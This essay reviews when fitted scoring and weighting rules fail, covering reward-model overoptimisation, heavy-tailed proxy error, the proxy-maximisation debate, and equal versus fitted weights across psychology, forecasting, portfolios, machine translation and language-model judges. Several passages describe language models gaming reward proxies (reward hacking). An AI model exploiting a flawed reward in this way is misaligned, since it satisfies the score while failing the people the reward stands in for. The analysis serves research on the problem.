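They also trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The seed therefore mattered much more on the pixelated images, but the differences between classifiers were still far smaller than the average drop of 56 points. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

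A larger training set did not remove the problem. The standard deviation across thirty classifiers first trained on a much bigger image collection was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. The medical results are less clear, because sampling noise could explain the variation between ten skin-condition classifiers on three of the four skin types tested.

Later work found the same pattern in reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data. They disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially if they came from different initial training runs. When one reward model was used to improve a language model's answers, the answers became closely tuned to that reward model, and the reward models tended to disagree more.

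### Choosing the items that score highest

Developers often use a fitted score to choose items as well as to grade them, which makes its errors matter more. In the polish example, suppose a pipeline draws 100 items from the target distribution and keeps the one with the highest fitted score. If everything is normally distributed, the judge's estimate of that item's quality will average about 1.98, but its true quality will average 0.51 and its polish 2.40. Choosing by the noisy reading alone would have given an average quality of 1.77.

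Picking high scores favours items that the score overrates, just as a weight search favours lucky candidates. Dividing $J$ by $a$, which doesn't change the order of the items, gives

$$\frac{J}{a}=c+e+4.7\,p.$$

In the target distribution, the error $e+4.7p$ has a variance of about 23, while quality has a variance of 1. The top-scoring items therefore rank high mostly because of polish.

Even so, choosing the top item is better than choosing at random. With normal distributions, an item's expected quality rises by 0.26 for each extra point of $J$, however high $J$ already is, so stricter selection in this example is inefficient but never harmful. It could do harm only if the errors followed a different pattern.

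### The tail of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, the goal plus an error, and in most of their results they assume that the two are independent. They then study the items with the highest values of $M$ as the selection gets stricter. The results depend on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Under a power law, the probability of an error of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\beta}$ when $x$ is large, which makes huge errors far more common than under a normal distribution.

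| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Expected goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure among the selected items slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Expected goal rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Expected goal rises, then falls back to the average of unselected items |
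| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation among the selected items approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation among the selected items turns negative |

To see why the goal falls back in the third row, compare a perfect item ($G=1$) with a worthless one ($G=0$). To reach a measure of $m$, the perfect item needs an error of at least $m-1$ and the worthless one needs at least $m$. If $\beta=3.5$, the perfect item is more likely to get there by a factor of

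$$\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\right)^{2.5}.$$

This is 5.7 when $m=2$, 1.27 when $m=11$ and 1.03 when $m=101$. Moderate selection therefore favours good items, but extreme selection favours items with large errors, almost regardless of their quality.

The factor never drops below 1, and this holds for any independent error. A better item needs a less favorable error to pass a given threshold, so it is always at least as likely as a worse item to pass. Items selected on $M$ are therefore, on average, no worse than a random draw from the same pool. The harm in these results is that strict selection does worse than moderate selection.

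Selection can do worse than a random draw only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thicker for worse items. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal among the selected items falls without limit. A judge could have such errors if it scored honest answers roughly correctly but gave a few worthless ones very high scores. Checking the average and variance of its error at each level of quality would not reveal the problem.

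Their theorems describe what happens in the limit, which may be far off. In one of their numerical examples, the goal and the error both followed power laws and the error had the thicker tail, but a harmful effect appeared only once selection had reached about the top four-millionth of items. The error in that example was small, with a standard deviation 1/256 of the goal's. When the goal is limited to the range from 0 to 1, harm starts much earlier. They suggest as a rough rule that if the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counter-productive. For a correlation of 0.99, this fraction is 14%. The rule is very cautious for a pipeline whose errors are close to normal.

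In the polish example, the error in $J/a$ is independent of quality in the target distribution, so the theory applies directly. If polish is normally distributed, selecting more strictly keeps raising average quality a little. If a few items have extreme amounts of polish, stricter selection will eventually find those items, and their average quality will be no better than the pool's. A benchmark from a different source may contain no such items, so the developer can't use it to estimate the tail of the polish distribution.

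El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes. They drew 100,000 versions of the system and tested them on simulated users whose tastes changed less in response to past recommendations than the real users' tastes did. The test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest test score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence, but it shows that the candidate with the highest test score can do badly on the true goal even when the two are highly correlated over all the candidates.

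*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the result on tails to training language models, where developers often penalise the model for moving far from its original version. If the error has a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while being hardly more useful than the original. Optimising under the penalty does make the model more useful if the error has a light tail and is independent of usefulness.

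An error can also do great damage because of where it occurs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The proxy reward is correct except in an intermediate state on the way to the real goal, where it is a twentieth of the reward at the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. It therefore gets the highest average proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state and never going to the goal.

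### An experiment with large and small judges

The main experimental evidence that selection can reverse a score's usefulness comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the large judge, stood in for people. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair "preferred". They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10%, and used the rest to train the small judges, which were proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

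They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy's favourite is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original distribution, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is

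$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats for $n=60{,}000$.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and between proxies, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the power law above. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using only values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted to known points.

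With larger proxies, gold scores rose higher and declined less steeply. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence whether the language model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

The proxies learned from ordinary answers, so their benchmark became unrepresentative only as selection changed the mix of answers. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because extra comparisons could help by reducing chance fit, by covering unusual answers better, or both. The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models resemble each other, so human opinion might diverge from a proxy sooner than the gold score did.

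The decline often starts only after a great deal of selection. In an article for general readers, OpenAI says that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach 10 nats. OpenAI also reports that choosing the best of just four answers significantly improved human preferences for a question-answering system. A pipeline that picks from a handful of items with a reasonable judge is probably still in the range where more selection improves the true objective, but a model trained for a long time against the same judge may be past it.

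Later research suggests that the decline doesn't depend on a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences deteriorate in a similar way when the trained model moves far from the original.

It is less clear how the decline depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. It therefore treats the number of comparisons and the distance from the original model as separate budgets, and examines how much distance a given amount of preference data can support. The analysis is theoretical, and the paper describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual aim.

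### A dispute over when partial scores fail

A judgement function can also leave out something that matters, either because nobody measures it or because it never varies in the benchmark and the search therefore gives it no weight. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about when maximising such a score must end badly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes that people value, with limited resources to divide among them. An optimiser maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. They first prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower a missing attribute a little more, use the freed resources to improve one that the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy.

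Whether people end up worse off depends on what they lose and what they gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition that others call Compactness. Roughly, the condition is that continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually either exhaust resources or push true value below any given level. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising every incomplete proxy would push true value below any given level, provided that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

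In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His main example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True value is $x+y$, neither attribute can be negative, and resources limit them to

$$2^x+2^y\le20.$$

The best state has $x=y\approx3.32$, with a value of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$, with a value of 4.25. That is a loss if the world starts at $x=y=3$, where the value is 6, but a gain if it starts at $x=y=2$, where the value is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether maximising the proxy does harm. It is too weak a condition because beauty cannot fall below zero, and here beauty reaches that limit soon enough to prevent a disaster.

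This objection doesn't refute the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves require at least one missing attribute to have a sufficiently low minimum. But they also write that the eventual outcome will be "unboundedly undesirable" whichever attributes the proxy includes, and a reader could easily miss the condition.

The objection that Compactness is too strong seems more damaging. Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales true value in his example to run from 0 to 1, keeping the ranking of states the same. The proxy still leads to the same state, and that state is still worse than the best one, but Compactness no longer holds. Because Compactness depends on the choice of scale, it does not explain why the proxy fails.

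Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one attribute that the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy will then miss the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if the present state has more than the minimum of some left-out attribute, and every possible state with the minimum of that attribute is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then lead to a worse state than doing nothing. In his example, Actual Balance correctly holds for the start at $x=y=3$ and fails for the start at $x=y=2$.

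Actual Balance gives the right answers partly because it assumes most of the conclusion. Once we know that the missing attributes will fall to their minimum, and that any state where a particular one has done so is worse than the present, there is little left to prove. The condition still gives us a clear way to test any particular score, which is to ask whether a world with none of the missing attribute would be worse than the one we have. The answer is plainly yes for a judge that ignores harm, and probably no for one that ignores the colour of the page background.

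Both accounts describe only the long run and assume an optimiser that can freely trade one attribute for another. A pipeline that picks the best of 100 finished clips can't make such trades, because it has to take each clip as it is. A system that learns to make clips that score highly comes much closer to being able to.

Both accounts also focus on proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a weight search more often gives an attribute the wrong weight. In Neth's example, a wrong weight usually does less harm than an omission. Maximising a score with weights of 0.7 on happiness and 0.3 on beauty gives a true value of 6.39, close to the best possible 6.64. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the true value is 5.17. Once the weight on beauty is 0.05 or less, maximising the score sacrifices beauty entirely, and the true value is 4.25, the same as if the score had left beauty out.

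## Experiments comparing fitted weights with equal weights

Equal weights are not estimated from the benchmark, so they cannot fit chance patterns in it, but they also ignore any useful information it contains. Since the early 1970s, psychologists, economists and translation engineers have tested which effect matters more by fitting weights on some cases and comparing them with equal weights on others.

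### Students, patients and ellipses

In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several ways of weighting signals on five prediction tasks. Dawes reviewed the results in his 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Every signal was on a common scale, with its sign set so that a higher value should mean a higher outcome. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome. It has four rows because two of the tasks used the same students and grades and differed only in who made the human predictions.

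| Prediction | Signals | Cases | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 11 | 861 patients | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 10 | 90 students | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 3 | 111 students | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 3 | not given | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

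Equal weights were bound to do well on the ellipses, because the experimenters had computed each ellipse's value from its size, eccentricity and greyness with a formula that treats the three identically. That result is therefore little evidence of how equal weights compare with fitted ones. Equal weights won two of the other three comparisons.

Equal weights lost the comparison with the most data, a psychiatric study with 78 patients per signal. Fitted weights explained 21% of the variance in new cases there, against 12% for equal weights. The Illinois study had nine students per signal, and the performance of its fitted weights fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on new cases, a selection gap of 0.12. An earlier report on the same data, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), attributed the wins for equal weights to too few observations per variable. At the time, Dawes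 thought regression was the best method given a reasonable sample.

The Oregon result is harder to interpret. The weights came from half the sample, or about 18 students per signal, which should have been nearly enough. But the correlation of 0.38 was measured on the other 55 or so students and has a standard error of about 0.12. Chance could therefore account for the whole difference between 0.38 and 0.48.

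Dawes and Corrigan were mainly challenging human judgement, and the results of that comparison were more one-sided. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the signs. The random weights had average correlations of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39 on the first three rows of the table, while the human judges averaged 0.28, 0.33 to 0.37, and 0.19. Dawes had argued in 1971 that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements works because it captures the expert's valid principles without the lapses. When random weights did about as well as such formulas, he wrote "I was wrong". Choosing the signals and knowing their direction seemed to account for most of the formulas' success.

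A study of bankruptcy tentatively supports the same conclusion. Loan officers judged which of 60 firms would fail and were right 74% of the time on average. Fitted formulas were right about 78% of the time on new cases. Dawes notes that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the 60 firms correctly. But the two-point gap between the ratio and the formulas amounts to about one firm in 60. The officers had also been given five ratios, and if someone picked the best one after seeing the results, its 80% may overstate how well it would do on new firms.

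### Why equal weights lose so little

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offered a proof that equal weights cost little even when the best weights are known exactly. Take $k$ uncorrelated signals, each with variance 1, and let $\beta_1$ to $\beta_k$ be the best weights for predicting an outcome that also has variance 1. Using a common weight $a$ in their place reduces the share of variance explained by

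$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\beta_i-a)^2.$$

Wainer supposes that each $\beta_i$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and sets $a=0.5$. He puts the expected loss at $k/96$. His integral leaves out the probability density, which is 2 on an interval of length one half, so the correct figure is twice as large:

$$k\int_{-1/4}^{1/4}2\gamma^2\,d\gamma=\frac{k}{48}.$$

The conclusion still holds after the correction. With three such signals, the best weights explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights explain 75%. With four, the best weights would have to explain 108%, which is impossible, so the theorem cannot apply to long lists of uncorrelated signals with weights this large.

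A judgement function often needs only to put items in the right order, and for that the correlation matters more than the size of the errors. If the signals are uncorrelated, equal weights keep a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v^2}}$$

of the best possible correlation, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean. When one of two signals deserves twice the weight of the other, $v$ is one third and equal weights keep 95%. When only one signal in ten carries any information, $v$ is 3 and they keep 32%.

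The exact weights usually matter less when the signals are positively correlated. The scores $x+2y$ and $2x+y$ correlate at 0.80 if $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated, and at 0.93 if $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.5.

These calculations assume that the best weights are known. Fitted weights also carry the error of estimating them. Under the usual assumptions of regression with normally distributed data, fitting $k$ weights on $n$ cases costs about $k(1-R^2)/(n-k-1)$ in squared error, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the best weights explain. Equal weights on the best common scale cost $k$ times the variance of the $\beta_i$. Fitting therefore pays when

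$$n-k-1>\frac{1-R^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta)}.$$

Suppose ten uncorrelated signals together explain 30% of the variance. If their best weights are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, fitted weights beat equal weights only above about 290 cases. If a few signals account for nearly all the explained variance and the standard deviation is 0.15, about 42 cases are enough. Dawes's rule of thumb, based on other people's simulations, is that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per signal before it beats equal weights. For ten signals that would be 150 to 200 cases, which falls between the two figures. For the five signals in Romitelli's video calibrator it would be 75 to 100 clips, but the calibrator starts searching at ten clips.

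Wainer went further, believing that unequal weights were very rarely worth using for prediction, even with a large sample. He disagreed on this with Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who had studied equal weights the year before. The psychiatric data count against his view, because equal weights explained only 12% of the variance when 21% could have been explained.

His own recipe also involves some fitting. He suggests running a regression to choose the signals and their signs, dropping signals with small weights and low correlations and reversing any with large negative weights. This is a coarse search over weights of −1, 0 and +1, and ten signals allow $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations. An equal-weights rule avoids fitting chance patterns in the benchmark only if its designer chose the signals and signs without using the benchmark.

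### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists ran into the same problem when they combined several forecasts of one quantity. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to find the weights that minimise the error of the combination. A plain average is one possible set of weights, so in principle the best weights can never do worse than it, but in practice the plain average often did better than the fitted weights. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in a 2004 article on output growth in seven countries. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, and found that the most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those least sensitive to how well each forecast had done recently.

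Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), attributed it to error in estimating the weights. Two forecasts are enough to show how. Suppose both are right on average, their errors are uncorrelated, and the error variances are 1 and 1.2. The best weight on the better forecast is $1.2/2.2\approx0.545$, which gives the combination an error variance of 0.5455. The plain average gives 0.5500. There is almost nothing to gain, and estimating the weight from $n$ past periods adds, for normal errors, an average of

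$$\frac{0.5455}{n-2}.$$

The estimated weight therefore beats the plain average only after about 122 periods, which is more than thirty years of quarterly forecasts. If the worse forecast had an error variance of 2, the break-even point would be about ten periods. The same arithmetic applies when a developer wants to combine scores from several language-model judges.

This explanation holds even if the economy doesn't change. If the better forecaster in one decade becomes the worse one in the next, that is a further reason for estimated weights to do worse than equal weights. A longer history then gives more precise estimates of weights that no longer apply.

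### Portfolios

An investor who divides money among $N$ assets faces a similar choice of weights. The standard theory, due to Harry Markowitz, derives the best mix from each asset's expected return and the way the returns move together. The naive rule puts $1/N$ of the money in each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than $1/N$.

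*1/N*, a 2006 draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, gives the details. They estimated a model's inputs from 120 months of data, invested on paper for the next month, then moved the window forward one month and repeated the process. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The table shows results for the basic Markowitz model on three of the datasets.

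| Dataset | Assets | Fitted, same months | Fitted, new months | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US market | 11 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 9 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 24 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

In two of the three cases, the optimised portfolios looked two or three times as good as equal weights on the months used for fitting, but they did worse than equal weights in all three cases on new months.

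DeMiguel and colleagues explain why with an example of two assets that each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The best mix is half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9%, the formula gives that asset a weight of 635% and sells the other short, with a weight of −535%. Near-duplicates do more harm here than in a bounded weight search like Romitelli's, because nothing limits how far the weights can move in opposite directions.

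Rules that forbade negative weights did better, as did rules that used only how the assets moved together and not their estimated returns. Shrinking the estimated returns towards a common value helped only a little.

How much data would fitting need? If the investor knows how the returns vary together and has to estimate only their averages, the fitted portfolio has the higher expected payoff once the number of months exceeds

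$$\frac{N}{S_*^2-S_e^2},$$

where $S_*$ is the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and $S_e$ that of equal weights. With values calibrated to the US stock market, 0.15 and 0.12, this comes to about 3,090 months for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50. Estimating everything gives the figures for which the paper became known, more than 3,000 and more than 6,000 months.

Those figures depend heavily on how well equal weights perform. When the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal weights 0.20, DeMiguel and colleagues' full formula gives about 320 months of data for 25 assets and 630 for 50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular version in which fifty funds require "about five hundred years" of data, and he warns that the research behind it is messier. That figure, equal to 6,000 months, is the result for one calibration and can't be generalized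 to all fitted weights.

Real markets change, so a failure on new months could be a selection gap, a transfer gap or both. The researchers therefore also simulated returns from a distribution that never changed, which leaves only the selection gap. With 10 assets, the Markowitz portfolio lost to equal weights when fitted to 360 months of data and won when fitted to 6,000. With 25 or 50 assets, it lost even with 6,000. Estimation error alone can therefore make fitted weights do worse than equal weights. However, the researchers acknowledge that equal weights were already close to the best portfolio in the simulated market, which made them hard to beat.

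Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study on six of the datasets, with returns up to 2023 and trading costs deducted. Again, no strategy beat equal weights throughout. But the original strategies beat equal weights significantly on the Sharpe ratio 19 times, compared with five in the original study. Chance alone would produce about seven such wins, because there were 72 comparisons and the count includes any result significant at the 10% level. Two of the 19 wins belong to the market portfolio, which involves no fitting, but the remaining 17 are still more than chance would explain. Gelmini and Uberti think the likely cause is the greater volatility of recent markets.

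When the window grew to include all earlier months, the Markowitz model's Sharpe ratio on 11 industry portfolios rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. This took at most about 40 years of data, not centuries. On the US sectors, with a history half as long, equal weights still had the higher ratio, 0.22 against 0.12 for the Markowitz model.

### Tuning machine translation

Searches like Romitelli's were used longest and most successfully in machine translation. The statistical systems of the early 2000s generated many translations of each sentence and ranked them by a weighted sum of signals, such as how fluent the English was, how probable each phrase was as a translation, and how many words the translation used. Developers had been setting the weights to make the reference translations as probable as possible. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine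 Translation* (2003), Franz Och instead used a development set of fewer than a thousand sentences to choose the weights whose top-ranked translations scored best on an automatic measure of quality, such as BLEU. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with human ones.

The search varies one weight at a time. Each candidate translation's total is a linear function of that weight, so the translation with the highest total changes only where two lines cross. The program can find every crossing, compute the score for the whole development set between each pair of neighboring crossings, and move the weight into the interval with the best score. It repeats this for the other weights and from several starting points. Then it translates the development set again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats the search until no new candidates appear.

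The method became standard under favourable conditions. There were few weights to fit, each sentence supplied many candidates to compare, and nobody had reason to expect that a word count and a phrase probability should have equal weight. Problems appeared when researchers used the method for more demanding tasks.

Jonathan Clark and colleagues, in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (2011), tuned the same systems repeatedly and got different weights and test scores each time. The scores could differ enough to make a useless change to a system look like an improvement. They advised researchers to tune several times and report how much the results varied. Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May, in *Tuning as Ranking* (2011), built artificial problems with known correct weights and found that minimum error rate training recovered the weights well when there were few of them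 but failed as the number grew.

Och found that tuning to a given measure usually produced the best test score on that measure. Daniel Cer, Christopher Manning and Daniel Jurafsky tested this more widely in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (2010), and also asked people which translations they preferred. Translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, agreed well with human judgements of finished translations. Yet people tended to prefer the output of systems tuned to BLEU over that of systems tuned to edit rate. A measure can therefore rank existing outputs well and still be a poor tuning target. More development sentences would not help, since neither the selection gap nor the transfer gap covers a label that differs from what people want.

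### Where equal weights fail

The tests that made equal weights famous were run under conditions that favored them. People who knew the subject had chosen Dawes's signals, and all of the signals had the correct sign. Dawes himself says that experts are needed to choose and code the signals. For example, his rule for predicting a couple's happiness subtracts the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking, and no data were needed to know which rate to subtract. Among 27 people who kept records, this difference correlated at 0.40 with their ratings of their happiness, though neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

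The correct sign is less obvious for a signal such as answer length. Suppose five uncorrelated signals each correlate at 0.30 with quality. A score that weights them equally correlates at 0.67 with quality. If the designer gives one signal the wrong sign, the correlation falls to 0.40, much worse than the 0.60 from leaving that signal out. A regression on a few hundred cases would almost certainly get the sign right.

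A less obvious mistake is to count the same thing more than once. Suppose two signals are uncorrelated with each other, and accuracy has a correlation of 0.60 with quality while length has a correlation of 0.10. The best weights give a score whose correlation with quality is 0.61, and equal weights give 0.49. If the designer instead records length in four practically identical ways, as words, sentences, paragraphs and characters, "equal" weights put four fifths of the total on length, and the correlation drops to 0.24. The designer may not realize that he is choosing weights each time he adds a signal to the list.

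Dawes's own favourite example of equal weighting shows this to some extent. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the parties could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed equal weights, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored highest. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated in the ballistics experts' ratings, so in effect one property of the bullet had two thirds of the weight. The council may well have wanted that, because injuries to suspects and injuries to bystanders are separate harms, but nobody could tell from the experts' ratings whether it should.

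Equal weights can also waste a signal whose only use is to correct another. Suppose a reviewer's rating is the true quality of a work plus the reviewer's leniency, in equal parts, and a second signal measures leniency exactly, from the reviewer's other ratings. Leniency is uncorrelated with quality, so Wainer's procedure might well discard the second signal, leaving only the rating, which has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Adding the two standardized signals with equal positive weights lowers the correlation to 0.38. A regression recovers quality perfectly by subtracting leniency from the rating. Wainer calls this a suppression effect and says that persistent negative weights may be a sign of it.

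Equal weights do not remove the transfer gap either. In the earlier example of polish and quality, they lost much of their accuracy in use, though less than the fitted weights did. If the noisy reading had lost its value instead and polish had kept it, the fitted weights would have been the safer choice, because they depend mostly on polish. A designer who knows only the benchmark cannot tell which change will happen.

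## Experiments with language-model judges

Like a forecaster or an investor, a developer who combines verdicts from several language models must choose whether to fit the weights or leave them equal. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how many labels fitting needs. Most of these experiments test the fitted rule on new items from the same datasets. This prevents chance fit from inflating the reported score, but it cannot detect a transfer gap, which is a drop in performance on different data.

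### Weighted sums and lookup tables

Zhu and colleagues had seven language models judge items from four public datasets. Six of the models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the seventh, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is stronger. In RewardBench, LLMBar and Arena100K, the judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie. In SummEval, it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

The researchers compared two ways of turning the verdicts into one prediction: a weighted sum and a lookup table with one entry for each pattern of verdicts, such as A, A, B, tie, A, B, A. Each entry is roughly the average label of the fitting examples with that pattern, and a pattern that never occurred gets the overall average. A lookup table can represent any rule, even one that uses the third judge's verdict only when the fifth disagrees. But seven judges with three possible verdicts can produce $3^7=2{,}187$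 patterns, and seven ratings from 1 to 5 can produce 78,125, so most patterns have few or no labels.

Zhu and colleagues fitted weighted sums and lookup tables on between 20 and 800 labels, used separate labels to choose among the fitted versions, and measured the squared error on a third set. They repeated this on 30 random splits of each dataset. The weighted sums had the lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The lookup tables had the lower average error once on SummEval and three times on Arena100K, though never clearly. The largest difference was on LLMBar with 300 labels, where the weighted sum had an error of 0.183 and the lookup table 0.204. A rule that always predicts 50% would have an error of 0.25.

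The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 30 splits as independent results even though they share most of their items. At 300 labels, each LLMBar split uses 700 of the dataset's 838 rows.

Lookup tables do better when the verdicts interact. In an artificial dataset, the label depended on whether the number of yes verdicts from six judges was odd or even. A weighted sum fits such a rule poorly, because one more yes reverses the answer. The lookup table needs only $2^6=64$ entries, one for each pattern of verdicts. With 16 labels, 77% of the test items had a pattern that was missing from the labeled data, and the table's error was 0.224. With 512 labels, no pattern was missing, and the error was 0.061. Its error was lower than that of the weighted sums at every number of labels reported, from 16 to 2,048.

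The four real datasets showed little sign of interactions between verdicts. Adding products of pairs of verdicts to the weighted sum did not lower the error on any of them.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between reweighting a judge's verdicts and retraining the judge. The researchers had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, with a separate question for each attribute. They then fitted one weight per attribute to each source's reference labels, leaving the model unchanged. For four of the judges, they compared this with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. The table shows the change in agreement with the reference labels, in percentage points, on new pairs from the same sources.

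| Labels per source | Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Reweighting | +2.23 | +0.47 | −0.83 | −0.24 |
| 64 | Reweighting | +2.18 | +1.09 | −0.25 | +1.44 |
| 128 | Reweighting | +2.93 | +1.50 | +1.08 | +2.07 |
| 256 | Reweighting | +3.99 | +4.06 | +1.67 | +3.25 |
| 256 | Fine-tuning | +1.91 | −0.31 | +0.17 | −2.10 |
| All, about 2,200 on average | Reweighting | +5.69 | +4.84 | +3.49 | +5.13 |
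| All, about 2,200 on average | Fine-tuning | +9.15 | +6.76 | +4.86 | +1.57 |

Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all the labels. A flexible method can use information that a weighted sum of fixed attributes leaves out, but it needs more labels to do so.

### Equal weights for judges and for questions

Most of the weighted-sum rules had fitted weights, so their 16 wins are not wins for equal weights. Zhu and colleagues also report the error of a plain average of the seven verdicts. They used a fitted curve to turn the average into a probability, but this curve can't rank a lower average above a higher one. The table compares the errors for each dataset at its largest number of labels.

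| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Best single judge | Plain average of seven | Weights from each judge's accuracy | Weights from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.219 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.231 |

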